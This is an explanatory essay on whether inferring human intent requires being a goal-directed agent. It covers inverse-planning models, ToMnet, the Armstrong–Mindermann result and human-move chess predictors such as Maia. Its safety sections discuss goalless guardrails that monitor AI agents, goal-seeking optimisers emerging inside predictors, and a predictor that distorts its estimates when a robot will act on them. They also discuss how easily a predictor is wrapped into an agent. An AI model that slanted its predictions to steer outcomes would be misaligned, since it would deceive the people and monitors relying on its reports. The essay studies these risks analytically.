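# Can a system model human intent without being a general agent?

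## The claim and how to test it

Intent modelling means inferring what a person wants, believes or is trying to do from their words, actions or situation. Machines have done it in small ways for decades. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an old Symbolics Lisp Machine whose operating system had a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When an instruction produced an error, the user could type DWIM, and surprisingly often the machine then did the right thing.

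Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems act as people intend, want machines to infer purposes that nobody spelled out, which is harder than interpreting faulty commands. One claim is that a machine that can do this must also be a general, goal-directed agent. A goal-directed agent chooses its actions because of the outcomes it expects, and a general one does so across many kinds of task and over long sequences of steps. If the claim is true, no machine can understand people well without pursuing goals itself.

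Suppose a host tells a household robot to clear the table before the guests come. The table has dirty plates, a pizza box and three wrapped presents for the guests on it. The robot could satisfy the literal instruction by emptying the table and throwing the presents in the rubbish. To avoid that, it needs some representation of why people wrap things, who these presents are for, and what a host means by "clear" an hour before a party, none of which the instruction states.

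Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, ranks systems by how much of this they can do. At the bottom, a system has no model of human intentions, so its plan for curing a cancer might kill the patient, and its operators must vet every side effect. One level up, a general notion that people care about health rules out most such plans. Higher still, a system has a model that predicts users' behavior well enough to infer from their writings why they gave the order. Above that, its model can detect when some further fact would change a user's mind. The presents example requires a system around the middle of the hierarchy.

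### Why alignment researchers care

A system that understood human intent without being an agent would be useful for monitoring AI agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail, a system with no goals that estimates the probability of various harms from an action an AI agent is about to take, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail has to know a lot about people, because many harms depend on what someone would have objected to. If that knowledge made the guardrail an agent, it would have its own goals and would need a guardrail too.

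Arbital makes a similar distinction between an intent model that only flags suspicious plans generated by another process, which is safer, and one that originates plans people do not fully supervise. The second is a very complicated system of goals, harder to train and more likely to break. People may also stop checking the system if it reads them correctly 99% of the time.

People disagree about how useful an intent model without goals would be. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, could already tell good outcomes from bad nearly as well as an average person, and in a form people could read. A successor might then serve as an adequate "human value function" for other systems to consult. One commenter replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also a short instruction, and that nobody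 thinks it solves alignment. Others answered that a stranger lacks the context and speed of a built-in language model. That seems right, but the commenter's objection still has some force, because a judgement about what people want is only one component, and something else has to make a powerful system act on it.

### The knowledge step and the agency step

The claim combines two separate ideas. The first, the knowledge step, is that reading subtle intent takes broad knowledge of the world. The second, the agency step, is that a system with such knowledge must pursue goals.

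*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is the classic illustration of how much a simple wish leaves out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. You can't give the device instructions in English, so you specify that she should end up far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. You forbid explosions, and she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new rule covers one case, and the list of rules grows towards a list of your judgements on every possible course of events. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

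The essay's conclusion is about what a wish must contain. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky objects to readers who take the essay to show that a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values, a claim he calls obviously false. The essay supports the knowledge step only by extension. If a full account of what somebody wants is that long, a system that predicts the person's verdict in every case must hold something comparable. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that an adequate description of a single task such as "cure cancer", including side effects, might be simpler than a description of everything people value, though still difficult. A robot can spare the presents without an answer to one of Yudkowsky's other questions, whether to trade the family dog's life for your mother's. So the knowledge step looks sound, provided "broad" means broad enough for the task.

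The agency step does not follow from it. Suppose we kept only the component of the robot that looks at the table, and all it did was output, for each object, the probability that the host would be upset to find it in the rubbish. It might return 0.02 for the pizza box and 0.99 for a present. Those numbers draw on all the knowledge about hosts, guests and gifts, yet the component moves nothing, prefers no state of the table, and would return the same numbers if the robot could not move.

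A description like this shows that the combination involves no contradiction, but not that anybody can build the component to a high standard, or that it would not come to pursue goals internally along the way. Bengio and colleagues say confidently that scientific modelling of agents, including humans, "does not require the modeler themselves to be an agent". This is a premise of their research plan, and it needs evidence from working systems.

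### Predictors, policies and agents

The component at the table is a predictor, which means it outputs a probability or a forecast and was trained to make that output accurate. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One object can be both. For example, a file listing the chances that a commuter turns left or right at each junction is only a forecast until a car starts choosing its turns by sampling from it, which makes the file a policy too.

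Planning means comparing possible courses of action by their expected results before choosing one. It can be hard to detect from outside. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess program that searches a tree of moves with a neural network that proposes a move immediately. They count both as planning, though the network plans implicitly, through behaviour it learned in training.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah distinguishes a goal-directed agent from a system that merely behaves well. For Shah, attributing a goal to a system means predicting what it will do in circumstances it has not met before. He compares two tic-tac-toe players that play identically. One works out the best move from the rules with minimax, a procedure that assumes the opponent will also play as well as possible. The other looks up its move in a giant table. If the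 rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays optimally, but the table player loses even to a weak opponent. Whether a system searches over actions does not determine whether it has a goal. A program that searches for actions beginning with the letter A has no goal in the relevant sense, and humans often pursue goals with no explicit goal written into their brains.

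A system that cannot act physically may still be an agent. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has almost no affordances but may have many goals. Similarly, a program that only prints text might choose the text for its effect on the reader.

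This matters most for language models, because their training comes in stages. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions, reason or carry out tasks. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, see a source of agency in both stages. A model that learns to reproduce human writing plausibly learns to reproduce human drives, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them.

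### Three readings of the agency step

The strongest version of the agency step is that no system, however it is built, could even in principle model human purposes well without pursuing goals. The best-known argument against this is in Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). Much writing on AI risk had assumed that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The assumption drew support from coherence arguments, which show that anyone who has preferences but does not follow expected utility theory can be exploited. Shah points out that these arguments start from preferences and give no reason why an intelligent system must have any. A programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without rating their consequences, and making the algorithm more intelligent does not change that. A superintelligent system would presumably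 understand people, so the point applies to intent modelling too. Shah claims only that nobody knows enough to rule out a superintelligent system without goals, and does not claim to know how to build one.

Yudkowsky's statements do not support attributing the claim of necessity in principle to him. In a reply beneath Barnett's post, he writes that at no time since 1996 has he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human will approve of. He considers accurate prediction theoretically straightforward and shaping a system's preferences theoretically hard. This separates knowing what people want from wanting to provide it. It leaves open whether a system that knows so much must want anything at all, and Yudkowsky does not say in that reply that it must.

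Mitchell comes nearer to the claim in her column for Quanta Magazine, where she doubts that a machine could become superintelligent with no goals of its own and then have humans insert some. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports this picture, since human intelligence is closely tied to goals, a sense of self and a social setting. But her subject is general intelligence, her evidence comes only from humans, and she concludes only that such a machine is unlikely.

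On a weaker reading, simple programs may infer simple purposes without having any of their own, but agency becomes unavoidable past some level of skill. One argument for this starts from limited computing time. A very good predictor has to choose which calculations to run, and choosing them well is already a kind of goal-directed action. This seems too quick, because directing one's own calculations towards an accurate forecast, due in a moment, is very different from influencing events in the world. A stronger argument is that memorised habits don't help to forecast what a determined person will do in a situation nobody has met before, so the predictor must work out which action would serve that person's goal. That is planning, though on behalf of the person in the forecast. The hard question is whether the planning stays confined to the forecast as skill rises. Bengio and colleagues take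 seriously the worry that an optimiser with goals of its own could emerge inside a system whose training rewarded only prediction.

AI reached the language ability of GPT-3 and GPT-4 before it matched humans in general science, which is some evidence that a system can become skilled at reading people without first acquiring every other ability. Barnett quotes an admission, apparently by a colleague of Yudkowsky's, that neither of them had expected this order. This evidence bears on breadth of ability more than on goals.

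The mildest reading of the claim is that very good predictors without goals are possible, but in practice they tend to become agents because the conversion is easy or profitable. Shah accepts much of this, and thinks it quite likely that a superintelligent system would be goal-directed by default for reasons of economic efficiency. In a comment on Shah's post, Wei Dai argued that goal-directed agents provide efficiency "for free", so competition may push the alternatives to approximate them. Shah replied that a risk of catastrophe makes a system less efficient, if its builders can be convinced of the risk, but he granted that Wei Dai's argument weighed heavily with him.

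The conversion itself can be very short. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a route to misuse: ask the goalless system what one should do to achieve some goal, do it, feed back what happened, and ask again. In the discussion under Shah's post, Adrià Garriga-Alonso offered logic-based reasoners, which only prove or disprove statements, as the standard example of AI without goals. Shah replied that if somebody asks such a reasoner which action would maximise a given function, and then acts on the answer, the resulting behaviour is goal-directed. The reasoner is the same program as before. (Whether a system that only writes out plans is already dangerous is a separate dispute.)

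### What counts as a counterexample

A counterexample to the agency step would be a system that shows competence at reading people on a stated test but does not choose its outputs for their effects. The test is needed because "subtle" is vague, and without one a defender of the claim can always reply that what the system did was not subtle.

The condition about effects is harder to check. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It examines a definition on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every path is as good as every other, so aimless wandering looks just like a search for cheese. Even if there is cheese, it is unclear whether the mouse's goal is that piece, any piece,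 or relief from hunger. Garriga-Alonso made a related point to Shah, that with enough ingenuity one can describe a saucepan as a perfect optimiser of something.

These are good reasons to distrust a yes-or-no verdict on whether a system "has goals". They apply less to the narrower question of whether anything in the training or the running code favours outputs because of what happens once somebody uses them. Bengio and colleagues make the training half of this question precise. They call training consequence-invariant if it never selects a predictor for the downstream results of deploying its predictions. The updates depend on a fixed dataset and on the assumptions built in at the start, and no later outcome feeds back into them. An outsider with access to the training procedure could check this, but it would not prove that nothing inside the finished network pursues a goal. Bengio and colleagues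 argue that dangerous predictors would be rare under such training, given further assumptions, but they do not claim that such predictors would be impossible.

Behaviour can also provide evidence. If the component at the table had come to favour bare tables, it would have reason to report that the host would hardly miss the presents, and to distort its estimates more when a robot stood ready to act on them. An honest predictor should give the same estimate of what the host wants whether or not a robot will act on it. A planning routine inside the system does not by itself disqualify it, since the routine may only work out what a person with a given goal would do next.

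How much a counterexample proves depends on how the claim is read. A small program that passes an easy test is enough to refute the claim that modeling intent requires general agency in principle. To refute the claim that high skill requires it, a system has to read people about as well as skilled humans or the best agents do. Neither kind of counterexample refutes the claim that modeling intent tends to go with agency in practice, because that claim already grants that predictors without goals exist. Testing it means measuring how much work it takes to turn a predictor into an agent, which might be a short loop of ordinary code or months of further training.

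## Programs that infer goals by inverse planning

The easiest place to look for a counterexample is a program small enough that a reader can follow everything it computes. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes such a program, which takes the path of a dot through a maze and outputs the probability that the dot is heading for each of several marked goals.

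Inverse planning looks for the goal that would have made a set of actions sensible. It reverses ordinary planning, which looks for actions that will reach a given goal.

### From a path to a goal

Baker and colleagues begin by assuming that whoever is moving plans. The program holds a map of the maze and a cost for each move: 1 for a straight step or for standing still, and about 1.4 for a diagonal step. For each possible goal, it works out the value of every move from every square. This value, Q, is the negative of the expected cost of making the move and then carrying on to the goal. People dither and take wrong turns, so the program treats a better move as more probable, never as certain:

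P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, goal))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program divides by the total over all available moves so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the walker chooses good moves. At β = 0 every move is equally likely, and at high values the walker almost always makes the best one.

Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps gives the probability of the whole path under each goal. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then turns this around:

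P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anybody has moved.

Suppose a man comes out of his office, with café A at one end of the street and café B at the other. The program starts by treating the two as equally likely goals, and β is 2. If he wants A, a step towards A is worth 1 more than a step towards B, and if he wants B it is worth 1 less. Since exp(2) is about 7.4, a man who wants A steps towards it with probability 7.4/8.4, or 0.88, and a man who wants B makes the same step with probability 0.12. Because the priors are equal, the program gives A a probability of about 0.88 after one step. After a second step the same way, it compares 0.88 squared with 0.12 squared, and the probability of A rises to about 0.98. If only one passer-by in ten goes to A, the prior for A is 0.1, and the same two steps raise it to 0.45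 and then 0.86.

The 2009 program assumes that the walker can see the whole maze, but later versions do not. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the probability of each action depends on what the walker believes about the world, and the calculation infers goals and beliefs together. (Q is a cost in this paper, so the formula has a minus sign.) *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to social goals, such as helping another agent up a hill or getting in its way.

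### How well it matches human judgement

Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants 99 short animations of a dot moving on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with goals marked A, B and C and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. They told the participants that each dot was a member of an intelligent alien species, moving towards a goal. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The inferences of the best version of the program, which allowed an alien to change goals occasionally, correlated with the average ratings at 0.97. Its best-fitting β happened to be 2, as in the café example.

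In another experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. The same version's results correlated with their judgments at 0.95. In the last experiment, 23 people saw an alien's earlier trips and predicted its route from a new starting point. A version with subgoals (stops along the way) correlated with their predictions at 0.96.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that inferring goals requires planning, because a crude rule did nearly as well on two of the three tests. Under this rule, the alien probably wants whatever it has just moved towards. The rule scored 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second, so the last step seems to be enough to infer the goal for most paths.

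The crude rule fails when the evidence lies in a route the alien did not take. In some animations, the alien walked around the wall although there was a gap in it, then reached a spot where its latest moves fitted A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. To make that inference, a program needs to work out what the alien would have done with a different goal. The crude rule cannot do this, so it rated the two about equal. In the third experiment, where people had to apply an inferred subgoal to a new situation, an extended version of the rule scored only 0.54.

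The program is also very narrow, because Baker and colleagues supplied the list of goals, the costs, the effects of each move and the assumption that the dot was an intentional agent.

### A planner that does not choose the output

So this program does plan, and the planning is useful on the harder cases. Whether that makes it an agent depends on how the plans are used. An agent gives the planner its own goal and carries out the move that comes back, so the planner's ranking of outcomes controls what the agent does. The goal-inferring program uses the same planner only as a subroutine. It calls the planner once for every goal the walker might have, compares the results with the steps the walker took, and prints a probability.

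The café calculation does not compare the consequences of printing 0.88 with those of printing 0.5. If the owner of café B offered money for a lower number, the number would not change, because the calculation does not include the offer. Similarly, to recognise hindering, Ullman and colleagues' model has to calculate how an agent would act if it wanted to obstruct another, but the model does not obstruct anyone itself.

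A programmer could easily turn the program into an agent, because P(action | goal) is already a policy for every goal in the maze. If the programmer set café A as the goal, then repeatedly sampled a move and made it, the dot would walk to café A. This supports the mild reading of the claim, on which predictors become agents because the conversion is easy. But the new agent could only walk through mazes, because the conversion adds goal-directed action without adding generality. An easy conversion is therefore alarming only when the predictor already has broad knowledge.

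A defender of the agency step might reply that people understand others' goals by using their own ability to plan. On the simulation theory of human mind-reading, an observer runs their own planning machinery with somebody else's goal in place of their own. A rival theory holds that people apply a learned theory of how others act. Baker and colleagues note that their model fits either account. They propose a test that would measure how observers themselves plan in a situation and check whether inverting those plans predicts how they interpret others in it. If the simulation theory is right, human planning and mind-reading share a mechanism. That would explain why the two go together in people, but it wouldn't make the sharing necessary, since the maze program has a planner for other people's goals and no goals of its own.

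### A network with no planner written in

A hand-written planner works only when someone can specify the rules of the world and of the people in it. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to predict agents' behaviour from examples. They named it ToMnet after "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from these.

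ToMnet has three parts. A character net turns an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that summarises what sort of agent it is. A mental state net summarises the current episode so far in the same way. A prediction net combines the two summaries with the current state of the world, and outputs the probability of each next move, the object the agent will probably eventually take, and the squares it is likely to visit. The network is trained on many different agents, so it learns to characterise a new one from a few observations.

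The worlds were grids of 11 by 11 squares with walls and coloured objects. Some of the agents did plan, using a standard algorithm that finds the best route for a given set of rewards. ToMnet could infer from a single past episode how such an agent weighed distance against reward. If the agent had gone a long way for the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, its preference was unclear, and ToMnet leaned towards predicting that it would take a nearby object again.

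Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested whether ToMnet could predict the behaviour of an agent with a false belief, using a version of the Sally-Anne test from child psychology. In the original test, someone leaves an object in one place, the object is moved while they are not looking, and the experimenter asks a watching child where that person thinks it is. In the grid version, an agent that could see only the 5 by 5 squares around it passed its favourite object, which was blue, on the way to a compulsory first stop. When the agent reached that stop, the objects sometimes swapped places. ToMnet was given a view of the whole grid. If the swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would head back to where the blue object had been. A ToMnet trained without any swaps showed the same pattern.

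How much this shows is open to dispute. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) reports the criticism that deep learning systems may solve such tasks through shortcuts. ToMnet's predictions give this criticism some support, because it learned no sharp boundary between what an agent could and couldn't see, and it overestimated the effect of distant changes. A rule such as "nearby changes matter more" would produce similar errors. But when the agents had different fields of view, ToMnet inferred from past behaviour which ones saw further, which no single rule about distance can do.

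A shortcut would matter less for the question of agency than it does for psychology, because relying on shortcuts doesn't make a predictor more of an agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet to match what agents did, and the agents never reacted to its predictions. This fits Bengio and colleagues' proposed definition of consequence-invariant training. Rabinowitz and colleagues also point out that the observer "need not be able to execute the behaviours itself", and they left placing ToMnet inside an acting agent to future work.

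It would be too strong to say that ToMnet does no planning. Nobody wrote a planner into it, but the trained weights may compute something equivalent when they predict an agent that takes the best route through an unfamiliar maze. (Whether predicting much stronger planners requires search is a question for chess.)

### Successors from 2026

Both programs are now dated, and their successors are more capable. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 places, such as a classroom or somewhere to eat. A pedestrian might wrongly believe that some of these places are closed. Unlike ToMnet's summaries, this network's estimates of desires and beliefs are in separate channels that a user can edit. Replacing a wish to attend class with a wish for food shifts the prediction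 towards places to eat. Editing beliefs has a much weaker effect. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only about two percentage points.

Doering and colleagues also ran a Bayesian inverse planner on the same walks, a rare direct comparison between a system with a built-in planner and one without. Halfway along the path, the network named the right destination 36% of the time and the inverse planner 35%. With the whole path visible, the network reached 56% and the inverse planner 93%. The inverse planner had a large advantage because its formula assumes near-shortest routes and the simulator generated such routes. The network also averages over the whole path, which dilutes the last and most informative step. A built-in planner seems to help most when the walker does plan and the programmer knows how the walker plans.

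Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, applied the 2009 maze method to everyday stories. In one, two people at a food truck bite from the same burrito. Observers infer that the two are close, but less confidently if the nearest knife was far away, because inconvenience would also explain the sharing. To capture this, Chen and colleagues add a term for the discomfort of doing something so personal with this particular person. The value of an action is its reward minus effort and discomfort, and the discomfort shrinks as the relationship becomes more intimate. The model otherwise uses the same exponential formula and Bayes' rule as before.

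Nobody can list in advance everything that people at a food truck might have done instead, so a language model, Llama 3.3, suggests alternatives (usually two to four) and scores each for reward, effort and personal risk. A small probabilistic program then does the inference. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the program's predictions correlated with human judgements at about 0.99. Without the discomfort term, its predictions hardly changed with the relationship. Weights fitted only to stories about food also predicted judgements about shared earbuds, beds and secrets, with a correlation of 0.98.

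The 0.99 somewhat overstates the program's accuracy, because it is a correlation between averages over many stories and people, and because Chen and colleagues added one adjustment after looking at the errors of their preregistered version. The participants and settings were also all American. Still, the program infers unstated wishes and relationships in ordinary life, which is much closer to the case of the host and her wrapped presents than a dot in a maze is. This breadth comes from the language model, as one would expect from the knowledge step. The planning formula that connects wishes to actions is still a subroutine, and the output is still a probability.

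### What behaviour leaves open

Every inverse planner relies on an assumption about how goals lead to actions. In the café example, this assumption is implicit in the sign of β. If we set β to −2, the formula describes a man who reliably acts against his own goal. A step towards A then gives A a probability of 0.12, so the program infers that he wants café B. Observing more steps cannot show which sign is right.

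Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy p(R). A perverse planner, −p, treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so given −R it also produces p(R). A person who wants R and plans perfectly therefore acts the same in every situation as one who wants −R and always picks the worst action for it. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour, since the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

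Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help to identify what a person wants. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By this measure, the perverse explanation needs only two extra minus signs, and some absurd explanations are among the shortest, such as that the person wants nothing and simply has these habits. This holds for any "reasonable" programming language, a term they admit is hard to pin down. They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most of us would accept is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify human biases in detail.

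Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes an observer who knows exactly what a person will do, and shows that the person's goal is still undetermined. The theorem therefore does not limit the prediction of behaviour, and ToMnet can forecast an agent's next move without settling what the agent wants. The gap between predicting behaviour and knowing goals is serious for intent modelling, because people often fail to do what they want, and a helper that copied their failures would be no use.

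To close the gap, an observer needs assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The most common is that people choose well apart from random noise, which is the exponential formula with a positive β. This assumption fails when the mistakes are systematic. If a man resolves every morning to skip the bakery and gives in every time, an observer using the formula would conclude that he wanted the cake. Other researchers have built in particular biases, such as overweighting the near future, or have had a program learn the planner, starting from the assumption that it is close to rational. Doering and colleagues avoid the problem by training on the simulator's record of each pedestrian's beliefs and desires, which doesn't exist for real people. They do not claim that behaviour alone would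 reveal those beliefs and desires.

An observer does not have to be an agent to use these assumptions. Each one describes the person under observation, and a programmer can build it into a system that only prints probabilities. Being an agent would not remove the need for assumptions either. An agent could move the cafés around to see what the man outside the office does, but this would add nothing, because the observer in the theorem already knows what he would do in every case. The agent could also ask him what he wants, but his answer is more behaviour, and the agent would have to assume that he is honest and knows what he wants.

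A better argument for a link with agency starts from how often people agree about each other's goals. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, they must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Those assumptions may come partly from having wants of their own. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that people's access to some of their own mental states could serve as training data for reading the minds of others. A system with no wants would have to get these assumptions from labels, written accounts or hand-coded rules. One positive number is enough to model a walker in a maze, but modeling a real person would take a detailed account of human weaknesses and how much each affects a given choice. This would require a great deal of knowledge about people, but the system would not need wants of its own.

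## Chess networks that predict human moves

Chess players plan against opponents who are also planning, so their moves are harder to predict than a path through a maze. Websites have recorded billions of moves by players of every strength, and researchers can use these records to test whether a program has to plan in order to predict people who plan.

### Does predicting a player take the player's skill?

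*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that training a language model to predict internet text can demand much more than imitation, because the model has to give a high probability to what actually comes next, not just produce something plausible. Suppose a web page lists a large number followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a predictor that sees the large number first has to factor it to predict them.

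Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. To predict which errors you will make, an observer needs to know you in detail. An actress who uses that knowledge to play you on stage will make your errors too, but that doesn't make her as error-prone as you are. So a predictor may be more capable than it appears from its output.

Commenters disputed the essay's conclusion that the training task is harder than being a human. One objection was that a task has no fixed difficulty until someone specifies how well it must be done. Defenders replied that the essay needs only the weaker claim that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a system passes human level. That claim seems right, but it doesn't establish how much skill a merely good prediction takes.

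In chess, the argument clearly holds for perfect prediction. If a program could predict every move a grandmaster makes, anyone could play like a grandmaster by copying the predictions. A program that predicts half the moves correctly might need far less skill.

### Maia, a network without search

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) presents Maia, a neural network of the same type as AlphaZero's. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A tree search then plays out many possible continuations, focusing on the promising ones, and picks a move from the results.

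Unlike AlphaZero, Maia was trained on games between people on the chess site Lichess, to predict the move the player made rather than the best move in the position. It also does no tree search, and computes a probability for each legal move in a single pass through the network.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine versions of their chess network, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Ratings measure playing strength. The Lichess average was 1525, and a tenth of players were above 2000. They tested every version on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out the opening moves and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

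Maia's most probable move matched the human's between 46% and just over 52% of the time. Accuracy was lowest when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. Each version did best on players rated near those it was trained on. These figures are better than they sound, because no program could get close to 100%. *Maia-2* (2024) points out that even the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position.

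Chess engines built to play well were worse than Maia at predicting human moves. Stockfish, a leading engine that relies on search, matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, reached 46% at best. Reducing Stockfish's search depth weakened its play without making it more human. The deepest-searching versions generally predicted even weak players best, although they played far better than the people they were predicting. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes.

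Giving Maia the previous twelve moves, six by each player, raised its accuracy at predicting human moves by about 3 percentage points. Adding a tree search of only ten simulated continuations lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Taken alone, the second result suggests that planning ahead makes a model worse at predicting the moves of players who plan ahead themselves.

### Search held close to human play

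Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found the opposite, using the same Maia networks. Their idea was to let search adjust the human prediction without replacing it. The rule is:

new policy(move) ∝ human policy(move) × exp(value(move) / λ)

The human policy is the network's probability for the move. The value is the move's average result as estimated by search, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The number λ sets how strongly the new policy is kept close to the human one.

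Suppose a player has two reasonable moves. The network gives a quiet developing move a probability of 0.6 and a sacrifice 0.4, while their search values are 0.1 and 0.3. With λ at 0.5, the quiet move has a weight of 0.6 × exp(0.1/0.5) and the sacrifice has a weight of 0.4 × exp(0.3/0.5), both about 0.73. Dividing by the total gives each move a probability of about 0.50, so the search values cancel the predicted human preference for the quiet move. If λ were 5, the probabilities would be 0.59 and 0.41, close to the network's original prediction. If λ were 0.1, the sacrifice would have a probability of 0.83, and the prediction would mostly reflect the search values.

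The formula for the man outside his office was a special case of this rule. It gave both directions the same starting probability, and its β of 2 corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

The rule gives the policy with the highest expected value after subtracting a penalty for departing from human play. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Jacob and colleagues used this form of the rule for the board game Diplomacy. In chess they used ordinary tree search, which approximates a close variant of the rule, and changed a setting that controls how far the search can depart from the human policy.

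They ran 50 simulated continuations per position. Each network predicted the moves of players from its own rating band, and the table shows how often the top move matched the human's.

| Players' rating | Maia alone | Best restrained search | Weakly restrained search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

The last column largely explains the disagreement with McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg. Jacob and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to search settings taken from a standard engine, which is built to find strong moves. When search can easily override the human policy, it predicts a better player's moves, and accuracy drops most for the weakest players.

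Restrained search helped more with stronger players, adding only 0.2 points at a rating of 1100 but 1.1 points at 1900. It helped even more when a network predicted the moves of players rated above those it was trained on. It also tended to help more in slower games. For 1900-rated players, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and about 2.2 in the slowest games, though the second figure is uncertain because there were few slow games.

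The results suggest, but don't quite prove, that restrained search improves the fit to stronger players because they calculate more, especially when they have time. Restrained search also makes the predicted play stronger, so it would fit a stronger player better even if that player's strength came from recognising good moves at a glance. The larger gain in slow games supports the calculation explanation, but people also play better when given more time.

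### Better networks and stronger players

Later work confirms that for most players the gain from search is small. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a larger network called Allie on 91 million Lichess games. Allie also predicts how long a player will think, and it searches longer in positions where a human would think longer. On 884,049 test positions, it matched 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it, compared with 51.6% for Maia. Search improved the predictions only for players rated about 2300 and above.

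Improving the network helped more. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 scored 57.1% on that test without search and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The main change was a design suited to the board's geometry, which lets the network relate squares a rook's or bishop's move apart.

For the strongest players, though, search improves move prediction a lot. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, left Maia-3 unchanged and used Stockfish to score Maia-3's 16 most probable moves. A small additional network then learned how much to adjust each move's probability based on those scores. For blitz players rated 3000 or more, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson also trained versions with and without the engine scores on identical data, which showed that the scores caused the improvement. Stockfish plays far better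 than any human, but a network trained on human moves determines how much its scores change the prediction.

The elite group contained only 105 players, and Carlson had to remove a large number of accounts that belonged to chess programs or had been flagged for breaking the site's rules. The gains were largest in positions where Maia-3's top-ranked move fails to a tactic and the human avoided it. Carlson takes this as a sign of human calculation, but an undetected cheat using an engine would avoid the same moves. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, the gains were under 1%, but most positions in that range had no engine scores, so this shows little. Carlson did not test search on players rated below 2500.

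A chess network with no search program may still plan internally. Monroe and colleagues cite 2024 work that found evidence of learned look-ahead in a network trained by the Leela project. They also trained their own network to match the moves that Leela finds by searching, and it solved 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles by processing each position once. The score alone doesn't show whether the network recognises an enormous number of patterns or works out some continuations internally. Both networks learned from strong engine play, so they are only indirect evidence about Maia-3, which learned from human play. A good predictor of ordinary players' moves, then, needs no planner written into its code, but it is unknown whether it can predict well without any planning at all.

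### From a predicted move to a played move

Maia also plays chess. Three of its nine versions play on Lichess under the names maia1, maia5 and maia9. This required no retraining, only a short program that plays the move to which the network assigns the highest probability.

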